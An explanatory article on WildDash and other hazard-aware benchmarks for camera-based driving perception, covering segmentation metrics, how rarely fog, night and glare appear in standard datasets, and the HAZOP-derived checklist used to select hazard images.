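# Hazard-aware benchmarks for driving perception: WildDash and what such tests add to standard datasets

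## Driving perception, its standard datasets and the idea of a visual hazard

Driving perception is the part of a driver-assistance or self-driving system that turns sensor readings into a description of the road, including where the carriageway runs, what stands beside it and who is moving on it. When the sensor is a camera, the software is usually a neural network trained on street images labelled by people, and researchers compare networks by scoring them on images not used in training. A hazard-aware benchmark is a test built around images in which the scene is hard to see, for example because of low sun in the lens, snow over the lane markings or a dirty windscreen. A group at the AIT Austrian Institute of Technology published one such benchmark, WildDash, in 2018 and a much larger version, WildDash 2, in 2022.

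### What the software outputs

*Semantic segmentation* assigns a class, such as road, sky, car or person, to every pixel of an image. It does not separate objects of the same class, so three pedestrians standing shoulder to shoulder become a single "person" region. *Instance segmentation* gives each countable object its own mask (the set of pixels it covers), but does not mask uncountable regions such as road and sky.

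*Panoptic segmentation* combines semantic and instance segmentation. *Panoptic Segmentation* (Kirillov, He and colleagues, 2018) named the task and defined its format, in which every pixel gets a class and an object number, and pixels that share both belong to the same object. Classes are either "things", which can be counted (cars, people), or "stuff", which can't (road, sky, grass). Whoever builds the dataset decides which classes are things. The object number is irrelevant for stuff, since all the sky in an image counts as one piece. Because each pixel gets only one class and one number, panoptic segments can't overlap, whereas masks in instance segmentation can.

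*Object detection* is coarser. The software draws a rectangle around each object and names its class, usually with a confidence score. How far that score can be trusted, known as its calibration, is a separate matter. A box around a cyclist also includes a fair amount of the road behind, but boxes are much less work to label than outlines.

### How the scores work

The obvious way to score a segmentation is to count the share of pixels with the right class. In a street scene that share can mislead badly, because road, buildings and sky fill most of the picture, and an algorithm could miss every pedestrian and still get nearly all the pixels right. The usual measure is therefore *intersection over union* (IoU), which works class by class. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, define it as

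$$IoU = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

For the class "car", TP (true positives) is the number of car pixels the algorithm labelled as car, FP (false positives) is the number of other pixels it labelled as car, and FN (false negatives) is the number of car pixels it labelled as something else. A perfect labelling gives an IoU of 1, or 100%. The *mean IoU* (mIoU) is the unweighted average over the classes.

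In a hypothetical image of 10,000 pixels, 8,000 show road, 1,800 show car and 200 show person. The algorithm labels 100 road pixels as car, 200 car pixels as road and 100 person pixels as road.

| Class | TP | FP | FN | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 7,900 | 300 | 100 | 7,900 / 8,300 = 95.2% |
| Car | 1,600 | 100 | 200 | 1,600 / 1,900 = 84.2% |
| Person | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 / 200 = 50.0% |

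The mIoU is 76.5%, although 96% of the pixels have the right class. Half of the "person" pixels have the wrong class, and "person" has a third of the weight in the average despite covering only 2% of the image.

Cityscapes adds up the pixel counts over the whole test set before computing the IoU for each class, so large objects affect the score more than small ones. Suppose a test set held only two cars, a near one of 10,000 pixels and a distant one of 100. An algorithm that outlined the near car perfectly and missed the other would have an IoU for "car" of 10,000 / 10,100, or 99%. Cordts and colleagues therefore also report an instance-level IoU, which weights each true-positive and false-negative pixel by the average object size in the class divided by the size of the object that the pixel belongs to. The two cars then count equally, and the score falls to 50%.

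A panoptic output needs a score that also takes account of whether the algorithm found each object. *Panoptic quality* (PQ), which Kirillov and colleagues proposed for the purpose, starts by pairing the segments that the algorithm drew with the segments in the human labels. Two segments of the same class match only if their IoU is above 0.5. Since predicted segments cannot overlap, no two of them can each cover more than half of the same car, so there is never any doubt about which prediction belongs to which object. TP now stands for the number of matched pairs, FP for predicted segments without a partner and FN for real segments without one:

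$$PQ = \underbrace{\frac{\text{sum of the IoUs of matched pairs}}{TP}}_{\text{segmentation quality}} \times \underbrace{\frac{TP}{TP + \frac{1}{2}FP + \frac{1}{2}FN}}_{\text{recognition quality}}$$

Suppose an image shows four cars and the algorithm draws four outlines. Three match real cars, with IoUs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The fourth is around a reflection in a shop window, and the algorithm misses one real car. Segmentation quality is 2.4 / 3 = 0.8, recognition quality is 3 / (3 + ½ + ½) = 0.75, and PQ for cars is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, or 60%. The benchmark calculates PQ for each class and averages the results.

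PQ gives a distant car the same weight as a near one because the formula doesn't weight segments by area. It also penalizes borderline outlines heavily. An outline that overlaps a car with an IoU of 0.49 gets no credit and counts as both a false positive and a false negative.

Detection benchmarks apply the same overlap test to boxes. For the KITTI dataset, *Are we ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Geiger, Lenz and Urtasun, 2012) accepts a box if its IoU with a real object's box is above 50%, and counts a second box on the same object as a false positive. The score, average precision, averages precision (the share of the algorithm's boxes that are right) across a range of levels of recall (the share of real objects that it found).

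### Five public datasets

KITTI is the oldest of the datasets described here. Geiger and colleagues recorded it in and around Karlsruhe, on rural roads and highways, from a station wagon with four cameras and a laser scanner. Its detection benchmark has boxes around road users in 7,481 training and 7,518 test images, according to KITTI's *Object Detection Evaluation* page. A smaller KITTI benchmark has pixel labels for 200 training and 200 test images.

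Cordts and colleagues recorded Cityscapes in 50 cities, most of them German, between spring and autumn. The dataset has fine pixel labels for 5,000 images and coarse ones for another 20,000. The labels cover 30 classes, 19 of which count towards the benchmark, and people and vehicles are labelled individually.

*The Mapillary Vistas Dataset for Semantic Understanding of Street Scenes* (Neuhold, Ollmann and colleagues, 2017) presents 25,000 images chosen from a service to which anyone can upload street photographs, so they come from six continents and from cameras ranging from mobile phones to professional rigs. The labels cover 66 categories, and in 37 of these each object is labelled separately. A later edition, described in Mapillary's *Upgrading to Vistas 2.0* (2021), almost doubles the number of categories on the same images.

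*BDD100K* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) contains 100,000 videos of 40 seconds each, gathered from drivers in New York, the San Francisco Bay Area and other parts of the United States. One frame from each video has bounding boxes in ten categories, and 10,000 images have pixel labels in 40 classes.

*IDD* (Varma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2018) presents the Indian Driving Dataset, which the researchers collected in and around Bangalore and Hyderabad because they wanted streets with unclear edges, mixed traffic and loose observance of traffic rules. The dataset has 10,004 images from 182 drives, with pixel labels in 34 classes, including autorickshaws, animals and roadside strips that one could drive on if necessary.

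The field's *standard datasets*, such as Cityscapes and Vistas, are widely used and were recorded mostly in ordinary conditions. BDD100K fits this description least well because roughly half of its videos were recorded at night.

### Labels, splits and unfamiliar data

All of these scores compare an algorithm's output with *ground truth*, the labels that people made, which are slow to produce. Cityscapes annotators took more than an hour and a half per image, including quality control, to draw outlines from the back of the scene to the front. Neuhold and colleagues report about 94 minutes per image for Vistas. For KITTI's boxes, annotators used both the camera image and the three-dimensional points from the laser scanner, which gave them each car's position and heading as well as its outline.

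Ground truth is a human judgement, and annotators can disagree. When two annotators independently labelled the same 30 Cityscapes images, they gave 96% of the pixels the same label. Agreement rose to 98% when Cordts and colleagues excluded pixels that either annotator had marked as unclear.

Annotators give such pixels the *void label*, either because the pixels show something outside the list of evaluated classes or because the annotator can't tell what they show. The labels often do not record which reason applies, so evaluations usually ignore void pixels, and an algorithm's predictions there do not affect its score. To do this, PQ removes void pixels from predicted segments before matching and does not count an unmatched segment as a false positive if it lies mostly on void pixels.

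Leaving unclear pixels out of the score is reasonable for an occasional patch at the edge of a street scene. It is less reasonable when a driving system labels part of a glare as a car, where no human could make out anything, because the error does not lower its score. Zendel, Honauer and colleagues point out in *WildDash* (2018) that an image consisting entirely of such pixels is not evaluated at all.

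Dataset makers normally divide their images into three parts. The network learns from the *training set*. Its developers use the *validation set*, whose labels are also public, to compare versions and choose settings. They get the *test set* images without labels and upload their network's output to a server that computes the score. If the test labels were public, developers could tune a network to the test, perhaps without noticing. Cityscapes has 2,975 training, 500 validation and 1,525 test images with fine labels; Vistas has 18,000, 2,000 and 5,000.

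How the images are divided also matters. Consecutive frames from a moving car look almost alike, so a random split would put near-copies of the training images into the test set. Cordts and colleagues therefore keep all images from a city in the same split, and Varma and colleagues do the same with each drive.

Even a well-hidden test set is limited, because its images usually come from the same recording campaign as the training images, with the same cameras and similar weather. A good score on it is evidence about performance on more images of that kind. Data unlike a network's training data is called *out-of-distribution*. The difference may lie in the conditions (fog, darkness, another camera) or in the content (a vehicle that the network has never seen). Whether an image is out-of-distribution therefore depends on the training set. A street full of autorickshaws is out-of-distribution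 for a network trained only on Cityscapes but ordinary for one trained on the Indian dataset. *Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, the 2022 paper on WildDash 2 by Zendel, Schörghuber and colleagues, describes coping with out-of-distribution data as an active and largely unsolved problem.

### Visual hazards and driving hazards

Zendel and colleagues define a *visual hazard* as anything that can lower the quality of a vision algorithm's output, such as blur, glare or overexposure. It can arise in the scene (snow that hides the edge of the road), in the optics (raindrops on the windscreen) or in the image itself (compression artefacts). ISO/PAS 21448, a 2019 international guideline on road-vehicle safety, deals with the same problem under the name "triggering events". Zendel and colleagues use a separate term, *driving hazards*, for crashes and near misses, such as those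 in the database of SHRP 2, an American study of everyday driving.

The two kinds of hazard can occur separately. If a van pulls out in front of a car on a bright, dry afternoon, the result is a near miss, but the software that labels the pixels may have no difficulty because the scene is sharp and evenly lit. Any trouble that follows is a matter of prediction and braking. On an empty country road with the sun just above the horizon and half the image overexposed, nobody is in danger at that moment, yet the software may be unable to tell road from verge. Visual hazards matter because the two kinds can also coincide, as when a pedestrian steps out of the glare. Still, a collection of crash videos is a poor substitute for a test of vision, since many of the crashes may have happened in clear view.

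The definition uses "can lower" because a visual hazard is a potential cause of error, and how much it harms a given network has to be measured. A hazard also does not have to be out-of-distribution. Even if a network has trained on thousands of images taken through wet windscreens, a large drop can still hide a cyclist.

Measuring the harm a hazard does requires enough images that contain it and a record of which images those are. Standard datasets mostly provide neither, although Yu and colleagues tagged the BDD100K images with weather and time of day. A hazard-aware benchmark consists of images chosen for their visual hazards, with labels for the hazards in each image, so researchers can compute a separate score for each hazard as well as an overall average.

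## How rarely hazards appear in standard datasets, and why

Roughly half of BDD100K's videos come from night drives, but visual hazards are much less common in its pixel-labelled images. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021), in *ACDC*, checked all 10,000 of these images by eye to compare them with their own bad-weather dataset, and found only 1,346 that show fog, night, rain or snow.

| Condition | Pixel-labelled images in BDD100K | Expected number among the 2,000 test images |
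|---|---|---|
| Fog | 23 | 5 |
| Night | 345 | 69 |
| Rain | 213 | 43 |
| Snow | 765 | 153 |
| None of these | 8,654 | 1,731 |

The last column assumes an even spread over the training, validation and test sets. Five images are too few to measure how well a network performs in fog. If its scores on single foggy images had a standard deviation of 15 points (an invented figure), the average over five images would have a standard error of 6.7 points, compared with 0.7 points over 500 images.

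Sakaridis and colleagues report that about 40% of the images in BDD100K's detection set, which is labelled with boxes, show night scenes, against 3% of the pixel-labelled images. Yet Yu and colleagues describe the 10,000 pixel-labelled clips as a random sample of the whole dataset. A random sample would contain about 4,000 night images, give or take a hundred, so chance can't explain the actual count of 345. Whatever the reason, the part that researchers use for segmentation is less varied than the full dataset.

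Fog is also scarce in the full BDD100K dataset. *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025) mentions the shortage among the dataset's 100,000 labelled images. *Multi-label Scene Classification for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a set of 4,698 weather images drawn from BDD100K, for which the researchers had to generate synthetic fog to balance the classes.

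Sakaridis and colleagues had a reason to find fault with BDD100K, since they were offering an alternative, but the images are public and anyone can repeat the count. A more serious limitation is that the count covers only four conditions. It leaves out low sun, blur and dirty glass. It also leaves out reflections from inside the car, which Varma and colleagues say BDD100K's dashboard cameras often pick up. The share of images with some visual hazard must therefore be higher than 13%. Somebody would have to check every image against a fuller list of hazards to find out how much higher, as the WildDash group had already done for some stereo-vision datasets.

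Of the other standard datasets, Zendel and colleagues, in the WildDash 2 paper, call the weather and lighting in Cityscapes very uniform, and describe Mapillary Vistas and the Indian Driving Dataset as mostly clear and mostly daytime. They add that the Indian images come from only 150 driving sequences (Varma and colleagues give 182). Weather rarely changes much during one drive, so even with 182 drives, the 55 or so images from each probably show similar conditions. Varma and colleagues do mention some hazards in the Indian images, namely dusk, heavy shadows, dust and smog.

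### More recent counts

*Always Clear Depth* (2025) breaks down a test split of nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, by condition. Of its 6,019 samples, 4,449 show a clear day, 1,088 show rain and 602 show night. These counts add up to 120 more than the total, perhaps because rainy nights are counted twice. The split has much more rain and darkness than BDD100K's pixel-labelled images, but it has no separate group for fog or snow.

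Two datasets from 2026 are closer to balanced because their makers planned for it. *Heuristic Style Transfer for Real-Time, Efficient Weather Attribute Detection* (2026) presents one with 503,875 images from 227 public videos, labelled for 12 weather attributes. The main weather types are nearly balanced, but road spray and water or snow on the windscreen are still strongly unbalanced.

*FogDrive* (2026) takes its 132,996 frames from CARLA, a driving simulator, so it doesn't need to search for foggy footage. Each camera image has one clear version and three foggy ones, and half of the scenes take place at night. A simulator can produce any amount of fog, but *All You Need for Object Detection* (Haeri Boroujeni, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) counts the transfer from synthetic data to real roads as a difficulty. The proportions in both datasets reflect their makers' choices, so they can't be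 used to estimate how often a car meets fog or spray.

### Why the images are missing

Most drivers encounter fog and heavy snow for only a small part of the year. At BDD100K's rate, a researcher would have to look through about 435,000 images to find 1,000 foggy ones. Combinations are even rarer. If one image in 20 shows a cyclist, a set with 23 foggy images will contain about one that shows a cyclist. Haeri Boroujeni and colleagues give pedestrians crossing in low light as an example of what real datasets seldom capture. Rarity can't explain the shortage of night images, however, because night comes every day.

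Hazards are rare even when people search for them. For WildDash 2, Zendel and colleagues searched public dashcam videos for difficult scenes, yet fog, rain or snow in the air affects only 6.3% of the frames they chose, and affects 1.9% severely. Rain is hard to capture in a still image because the drops are often invisible or on the windscreen, which WildDash treats as a different hazard. Vehicles and people of very unusual appearance are a severe hazard in about 25 of the 5,032 frames (0.5%).

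Cordts and colleagues planned their Cityscapes recordings for good weather. They deliberately left out heavy rain and snow because they believed that such conditions needed specialised techniques and datasets. That was a defensible choice for a dataset about the complexity of city streets, but it caused problems once Cityscapes became the usual benchmark for driving perception in general.

Image processing may also have removed some hazards. The Cityscapes cameras recorded a wide range of brightness, which the researchers compressed into ordinary colour images, using a separate setting for each one. They acknowledge that the results look less realistic, but annotators found them easier to label. Adjusting each image separately probably removes some of the over- and underexposure that a cheaper camera would have produced.

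Even within a fair-weather dataset, scores can depend on the choice of recording days. Cordts and colleagues trained a network on their validation images and tested it on parts of the test set. It scored 3.8 percentage points higher on images from the end of the year than on the whole test set, and 4.5 points higher on images from cold days. They suspect that the softer light of cloudy autumn days helped.

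A team that records with its own car usually stays near home, so its dataset mostly covers one region. In the first WildDash paper, Zendel and colleagues report that the public segmentation datasets of the time were strongly biased towards Western countries, especially Central Europe. The Indian Driving Dataset covers a different region but has its own gaps, since Bangalore has no snow-covered roads. Region also affects which vehicles, signs and road surfaces appear in a network's training data.

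Collecting images from around the world is not enough to make hazards common in a dataset. Vistas covers six continents, but most of its images show sunny weather, presumably because people who upload street photographs also prefer to take them in daylight and good weather. WildDash 2 has frames from more than 150 countries, including over 2,000 from regions that earlier datasets had neglected, but collecting them also involved searching for difficult conditions.

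**Labels are slow to produce and hard to trust.** Sakaridis and colleagues report an average labelling time of 3.3 hours for their images of fog, night, rain and snow, about twice as long as for a Cityscapes image. That comes to about 13,200 hours for all 4,006 images. Much of the extra work went into a second round, in which annotators used a clear daytime image of the same place to work out what the unclear parts showed.

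Without such help an annotator has to guess or give up. *Map-Guided Curriculum Domain Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2020), an earlier paper on night driving, explains that underexposure, noise and motion blur can make whole regions of an image unrecognisable even to people. The ACDC paper criticises BDD100K for labelling its night and bad-weather images by the same procedure as its clear ones, which, it says, led to severe errors. If that is right, the 1,346 images are even less useful than their number suggests, because a network can lose points for correct predictions where the labels are wrong.

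Cityscapes excludes void pixels from both training and scoring. This has little effect in clear weather, because 97.1% of the pixels in the finely labelled images have a label. In thick fog, where many pixels are too unclear to label, it could remove the half of the picture where the fog is thickest. A dataset maker who pays for twice the labelling time on such images would thus get fewer scored pixels.

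Cordts and colleagues similarly left the rarest Cityscapes classes out of the benchmark. This makes statistical sense, because an IoU based on a handful of caravans would vary widely from one test set to another. It also means that a network can fail on every caravan without any penalty in the "caravan" class.

### What an average does to rare images

Suppose a benchmark computes a score for each image and averages them. A network scores 60 on 9,977 of BDD100K's pixel-labelled images and 0 on the 23 foggy ones. Its overall score is

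$$\frac{9{,}977 \times 60 + 23 \times 0}{10{,}000} = 59.86$$

If a network that scores 60 points on fog images failed completely on them, its overall score would fall by 0.14 points. The loss is the share of affected images multiplied by the drop in score on them, here 0.0023 × 60. If the network failed completely on the 345 night images instead, it would lose 2.07 points.

A loss of 0.14 points is so small that ranking by average score can put networks in the wrong order. Suppose a second network scores 59.8 on every image, including those with fog. Most people would rather have the second network in their car, but it would rank below the first because its average is lower.

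When a benchmark pools the pixels of all images before computing each class's IoU, as Cityscapes does, the effect of the foggy images on mean IoU depends on which classes the errors involve. If fog hides some road, the IoU for "road" barely changes, because the other 9,977 images contain so much road. But suppose trucks cover an area equal to 20 whole images across the dataset, and the network labels them all correctly but also labels every pixel of the 23 foggy images, which contain no trucks, as truck. With 20 images' worth of true positives and 23 of false positives, the IoU for "truck" falls from 100% to 20 / 43, or 46.5%. With 19 classes, that drop alone lowers the mIoU by 2.8 points, about 20 times the loss in the per-image example.

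So when results are pooled, a rare hazard may have almost no effect on the overall score, or it may lower the score by a surprising amount. Either way, a reader cannot tell from the overall score that fog was responsible.

### The case for an ordinary sample

Hazards can reasonably be left rare in a test set. If images occur in the same proportions as on the road, the average score estimates how well a network will do in ordinary driving. Suppose network A scores 62 on clear images and 20 on foggy ones, while network B scores 58 and 40. On a test set that is half fog, B averages 49 and A averages 41, but these averages don't estimate performance in ordinary driving. On a road with fog in 0.23% of images, A averages 61.9 and B averages 58.0, so someone who wants the fewest errors over a year of driving should choose A.

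Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025) faced a similar problem with dangerous traffic events in *WaymoQA*. They wrote questions about driving videos in which the critical event often lasts only 2 to 4 seconds out of 22. They warn that sampling only those seconds would over-represent hazardous states and weaken the comparison between normal and critical scenes. They used two normal images for every three critical ones, which allows the comparison but still gives critical scenes a much larger share than they have in the videos.

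The argument supports a representative test, but the standard datasets are not representative either. Cityscapes deliberately leaves out heavy rain and snow. The share of night scenes in BDD100K's pixel-labelled images is less than a tenth of the share in its detection set. For the Indian Driving Dataset, Varma and colleagues took more images around crowded places such as junctions. An average score over such a dataset estimates performance in the conditions its makers chose to record.

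It is possible in principle to have both kinds of information. If $s_c$ is a network's average per-image score in condition $c$ and $p_c$ is how often that condition occurs on the road, its expected score in ordinary driving is

$$\bar{s} = \sum_c p_c \, s_c$$

A hazard-heavy test can supply a system's score in each condition, and weather and traffic records could show how often each condition occurs. Weighting the scores by these frequencies would estimate overall performance, but only if the foggy images in the test are typical of fog on the road. They are usually harsher. Sakaridis and colleagues, for instance, kept only the parts of their recordings in which the bad conditions were intense, so their scores would probably understate performance on an average misty morning. Harsh images are appropriate for deciding whether a car should drive in thick fog at all, since that decision calls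 for the fog score by itself.

A hazard-heavy test also needs enough images, and the first edition of WildDash had few. In the same comparison as their BDD100K counts, Sakaridis and colleagues list 10 WildDash images of fog, 13 of night, 13 of rain and 26 of snow. BDD100K has more images of each condition. Fog makes up a larger share of WildDash, about 4% of its 226 images against 0.23% of BDD100K's, but ten images are still few to base a score on. Zendel and colleagues said in 2018 that they wanted more test images for each group of hazards, especially for the severe cases.

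## How WildDash was built from a risk analysis

To collect enough images of each hazard, a dataset maker first has to know which hazards exist. Trying out every possible image is hopeless. Even a small greyscale picture of 640 × 480 pixels, with 256 levels of brightness, can take

$$256^{640 \times 480} \approx 10^{739{,}811}$$

different forms, and nobody knows how to define mathematically the subset that shows, say, a tree. In 2015, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, in *CV-HAZOP*, turned to a method that chemical engineers use to work out what could go wrong in a plant. It gave them a long checklist of visual hazards, which the group later used to plan WildDash.

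### HAZOP and its transfer to vision

A *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP) starts with a model of the system, divided into parts. Analysts list the parameters that describe each part and combine every parameter with a fixed set of *guide words*, such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". For a pipe in a chemical plant, the parameter "flow" gives "no flow", "more flow" and "reverse flow". For each combination, the analysts ask what it could mean in practice, what it would lead to and whether that would be dangerous. Some combinations make no sense, but going through all of them makes the analysts consider situations they might not have thought of.

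Zendel and colleagues preferred HAZOP to failure mode and effects analysis, which starts from how each component can fail, and to fault tree analysis, which starts from an accident and works back to its causes. They chose it because it suits systems about which little is known at the start, and because its guide words help generate ideas.

The risk analysis uses a model that traces the path from light source to algorithm. Light leaves a source and crosses a medium, usually air. It then either enters the camera or hits an object and travels on. The camera turns the light into data, and the algorithm interprets the data. Every step can lose information, and anything that causes such a loss counts as a hazard. The analysts assigned each hazard to the place where the loss first happens, even if the error shows up only in the algorithm's output.

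The model has seven "locations": light sources, the medium, single objects, groups of objects, the camera's optics and mechanics, its electronics, and the algorithm. Between them they have 52 parameters. The medium, for instance, has transparency, spectrum, texture, wave properties such as polarisation, and particles. The team used the seven standard guide words of HAZOP and added ten for space and time, such as "spatial periodic" and "faster/slower". That makes 52 × 17 = 884 combinations. One combination can have several meanings, so the final list was longer, with 947 entries. Four of them, slightly simplified, are:

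| Location and parameter | Guide word | Meaning | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light source, intensity | More | The light is stronger than expected | Overexposed objects |
| Object, texture | No | The object has no texture | The algorithm finds nothing to match |
| Objects, positions | Spatial periodic | Similar objects form a regular pattern | The algorithm confuses them with one another |
| Camera electronics, exposure | Less | The exposure is shorter than expected | Underexposure hides details |

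The work took a year. The paper has four authors and thanks six other people for extensive contributions, including researchers from Siemens, Fraunhofer and Heidelberg. At least three of the authors covered each location, and the contributors then compared and discussed their results. This guards well against one person's carelessness, but less well against blind spots they all shared.

### From guide word to test image

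Entry 183 applies the guide word "less" to the medium's transparency parameter. The analysts took this to mean that the medium is optically thicker than expected, so less light gets through and the image has less contrast than the algorithm needs.

That description is still too general for choosing photographs. *Supplemental Material* (Zendel, Honauer and colleagues, 2017) therefore adapts each entry to stereo vision and describes an image that would test it. For entry 183, fog or haze in the image reduces visibility depending on the distance from the camera. Two people looking at the same photograph will usually agree on whether it fits the description.

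Applying the guide word "as well as" to transparency gives a scene containing two media of different optical thickness. Light bends where they meet, so objects appear displaced. The test image is a view into clear water with plenty of detail below the surface. Any driving researcher would have thought of fog without a checklist, but probably not of clear water. Clear water may not matter much to a car, though, so the generic list needs filtering for each task.

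### The stereo trials

Before building a dataset, the group tried the checklist on stereo vision, which estimates distance using two side-by-side cameras. A stereo algorithm looks for the same point in both images and measures its sideways shift, called the *disparity*. The disparity is larger for near objects than for distant ones.

In a first trial, reported in the 2015 paper, six experts reviewed the 947 entries. They judged 552 irrelevant to stereo vision and 289 relevant, and could not decide on the other 106 from the test images alone. They then searched KITTI and two editions of Middlebury, a collection of indoor scenes, and outlined the areas where they found a hazard. Zendel and colleagues ran six stereo algorithms on the three datasets. In all 18 combinations of algorithm and dataset, errors were 1.05 to 2.23 times as frequent inside the outlines as across whole images.

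Randomly placed boxes of the same size had about the same error rate as whole images, so the small size of the outlined areas does not explain the difference. The KITTI results are the least reliable. The dataset's laser scanner supplied ground truth for only 46% of the pixels, and for 37% inside the outlines, because reflections and very dark materials cause problems for the scanner as well as the algorithms.

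The trial also showed that different analysts could read the same generic entry in the list in considerably different ways. For a larger audit, Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2017), in *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, therefore agreed on a single wording for each entry before anyone looked for images. They set aside most hazards that involve time, which left about 750 entries, and quickly dismissed those unrelated to stereo vision. They discussed the remaining 350, merged duplicates and ended up with 117.

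The audit covered the public datasets with ground truth and at least ten test images, except for two very large ones that had only just appeared. That left Middlebury, KITTI, HCI Training (a set of difficult road scenes from Heidelberg), and two computer-generated datasets, Sintel and Freiburg. For each checklist entry, the analysts looked for at least one fitting image in each dataset. The affected area had to have ground truth and be large enough to matter, for example 1/64 of the image. If several images qualified, the analysts preferred one that showed no other hazard, and otherwise took the one with the strongest and largest effect. At least two people examined each dataset, and the team discarded entries on which the experts disagreed.

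The analysts found only 48 of the 117 hazards. No dataset had more than 16 of them, and 50 hazards did not occur anywhere. The other 19 presumably had candidate images that were disputed, too small or without ground truth. The paper lists 32 of the missing tests for other dataset makers to fill in. They include

- a scene of which one half is full of rain or snow and the other half is clear, as under a roof
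- a prominent rainbow in mist
- two cameras with similar amounts of dirt in different places
- a clean crack across the centre of a lens
- one of the two cameras slightly out of focus.

Several of these could easily happen to a car. Others, such as a camera between two parallel mirrors, are unlikely on any road.

Zendel and colleagues then ran a range of stereo algorithms and graded every frame by the percentage of pixels whose disparity was wrong by more than four pixels. A larger share of hazard frames than of all frames had over 20% wrong pixels, and a smaller share had under 10%. This held for every dataset and every algorithm.

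The audit shows that experts with a checklist can pick out images that are difficult for stereo algorithms. It is weaker evidence that they needed the checklist, because the analysts took the strongest example of each hazard, which to some extent selected for difficulty, and no comparison group of experts picked difficult frames without a list. The sample is also small, with 14 to 16 hazards per dataset and normally one image for each. Zendel and colleagues acknowledge that representative statistics need more than one image per hazard.

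### The first WildDash

For WildDash, the group moved from stereo vision to segmentation and had to start again from the generic list, because a hazard for one task may be harmless for another. For example, a stereo algorithm can't find points to match on the blank side of a white truck, but a segmentation network may easily label the truck correctly.

Zendel and colleagues therefore first defined the task. The algorithm gets a single colour image, taken facing forwards from a vehicle at roughly a driver's angle of view, and assigns one label to each pixel. They used the Cityscapes labels, adapted for use outside Germany. An autorickshaw, for example, counts as a motorcycle if it carries passengers and as a truck if it mainly carries goods. Tractors and construction vehicles are trucks, and a pedal-powered vehicle is a bicycle even if it has four wheels. These compromises let people submit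 a network trained on Cityscapes without retraining it.

WildDash's developers next removed most of the hazards that involve time from the checklist, since the task allows only one image. They then reviewed the remaining entries and reworded the relevant ones for segmentation. Removing time made the test much simpler but less like real driving. A car's software receives a stream of images and may be able to use earlier ones to compensate for a moment of glare, an ability that a single-image test can't measure.

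Ideally, each hazard on the list would have had its own score. There were not enough real images for that, so Zendel and colleagues merged hazards with similar effects into ten clusters:

| Cluster | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Blur | Motion blur, defocus, compression artefacts |
| Coverage | Anything that covers the road or changes its appearance |
| Distortion | Lens distortion, as from a wide-angle lens |
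| Hood | The car's own bonnet in the picture |
| Occlusion | Objects partly hidden by other objects or cut off by the image border |
| Overexposure | Overexposed areas, glare, halos |
| Particles | Mist, fog, rain or snow in the air |
| Underexposure | Dark areas, twilight, night |
| Variations | Unusual examples of a class, such as an odd-looking vehicle |
| Windscreen | Smudges, raindrops, reflections of the car's interior |

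Another reason for merging was that an image often doesn't reveal the cause of what it shows. A soft edge may come from motion or from a badly focused lens, and an annotator with only one frame would have to guess. The distinction doesn't matter much for a benchmark that reports how much soft edges degrade a network's output, but it matters a great deal to an engineer who has to fix the problem, because a poor score for "blur" doesn't show whether to work on motion, focus or compression. A shorter exposure reduces motion blur but doesn't help if the lens is out of focus, and neither a shorter exposure nor refocusing helps if the video was compressed too heavily.

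The particles cluster combined fog and heavy rain with light snowfall, and its first results varied widely. Zendel and colleagues announced in 2018 that they would split it in two. WildDash 2 still has a single cluster for fog, rain and snow, which is understandable because the team found few such images. Dividing the roughly 95 severe cases evenly among the three would leave about 32 of each.

WildDash's images come from dashcam videos on YouTube, whose makers had either published them under a free licence or given permission individually. A video qualified if the camera faced forwards and it showed at least one hazard, with some frames before and after in case the group later wanted to test algorithms on sequences. The team picked about 1,800 frames from these videos, aiming for a mix of countries, seasons, road layouts and traffic situations.

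Using uploaded videos was an inexpensive way to get images from many countries and cameras, but some of the hazards in them depend on where people mount a dashcam. A purpose-built camera might never capture the bonnet or the dashboard's reflection. The method also relies on what people choose to film and upload, and on a researcher noticing the hazard while watching.

Each frame then received a severity of "none", "low" or "high" for each of the ten hazard clusters, along with tags for the surroundings (city, highway, tunnel and so on) and the road layout. Severity is high if the hazard clearly affects large parts of the image or the appearance of people or vehicles, and low if the hazard is present but weaker.

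This rule leaves annotators to judge how large a "large part" is and when dusk becomes severe underexposure. It also combines the size of a hazard with its position, so a smear on the windscreen counts as low if it is in front of the sky but high if it blurs a cyclist. That makes sense for safety, but two images with the same grade may have little in common.

The main text of the WildDash 2 paper, which uses the same grades, calls them qualitative and doesn't report how often two people agreed on them. Random mistakes in grading would normally make a hazard look less harmful than it is. Suppose a network averages 50 points on clear images and 30 on severely affected ones. If a quarter of the images graded "high" are really clear, that group averages 35 points, and the measured loss falls from 20 points to 15.

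The grades also apply to whole images. In the stereo audit, the same group had recommended marking hazards within the image, because the unaffected surroundings can outweigh a small affected area. WildDash records that an image contains severe glare but not where, so the score for glare includes pixels that the glare did not affect.

The team chose 211 of the 1,800 candidates that together covered all the hazards without too much repetition. They put 70 into a public validation set and 141 into a hidden benchmark set, which also has 15 negative test cases. An annotation service drew the labels, and the team spent many more hours making them consistent.

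### WildDash 2

The second edition has 5,032 frames, more than 20 times as many as the first. Of these, 4,256 are public and come with labels. The other 776 form the hidden benchmark, including 144 negative test cases. Zendel and colleagues again chose frames from public dashcam videos by hand, graded them for the same ten clusters and used the grades to make the final selection. The videos come from over 150 countries ("more than 100" according to the WildDash website).

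Segmentation datasets define their classes differently, which makes it hard to train on one and test on another. For WildDash 2, the team combined the labels of Cityscapes, Mapillary Vistas and the Indian Driving Dataset into one list of 80. Some labels overlap, so merging identical ones was not enough. For example, a kerb has its own label in Vistas, but in Cityscapes it may belong to the pavement or to the terrain beside it. The team used two kerb labels so that a program can translate WildDash 2 labels into either scheme.

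The team also added "van" and "pickup", and relabelled the vehicles in all three older datasets to match. In the process, they found that annotators follow instructions loosely. Pickups count as trucks under the Vistas rules, but 2,654 of the 2,687 pickups the team found among the dataset's cars and trucks were labelled "car". A network that followed the written rules would have lost points on nearly all of them.

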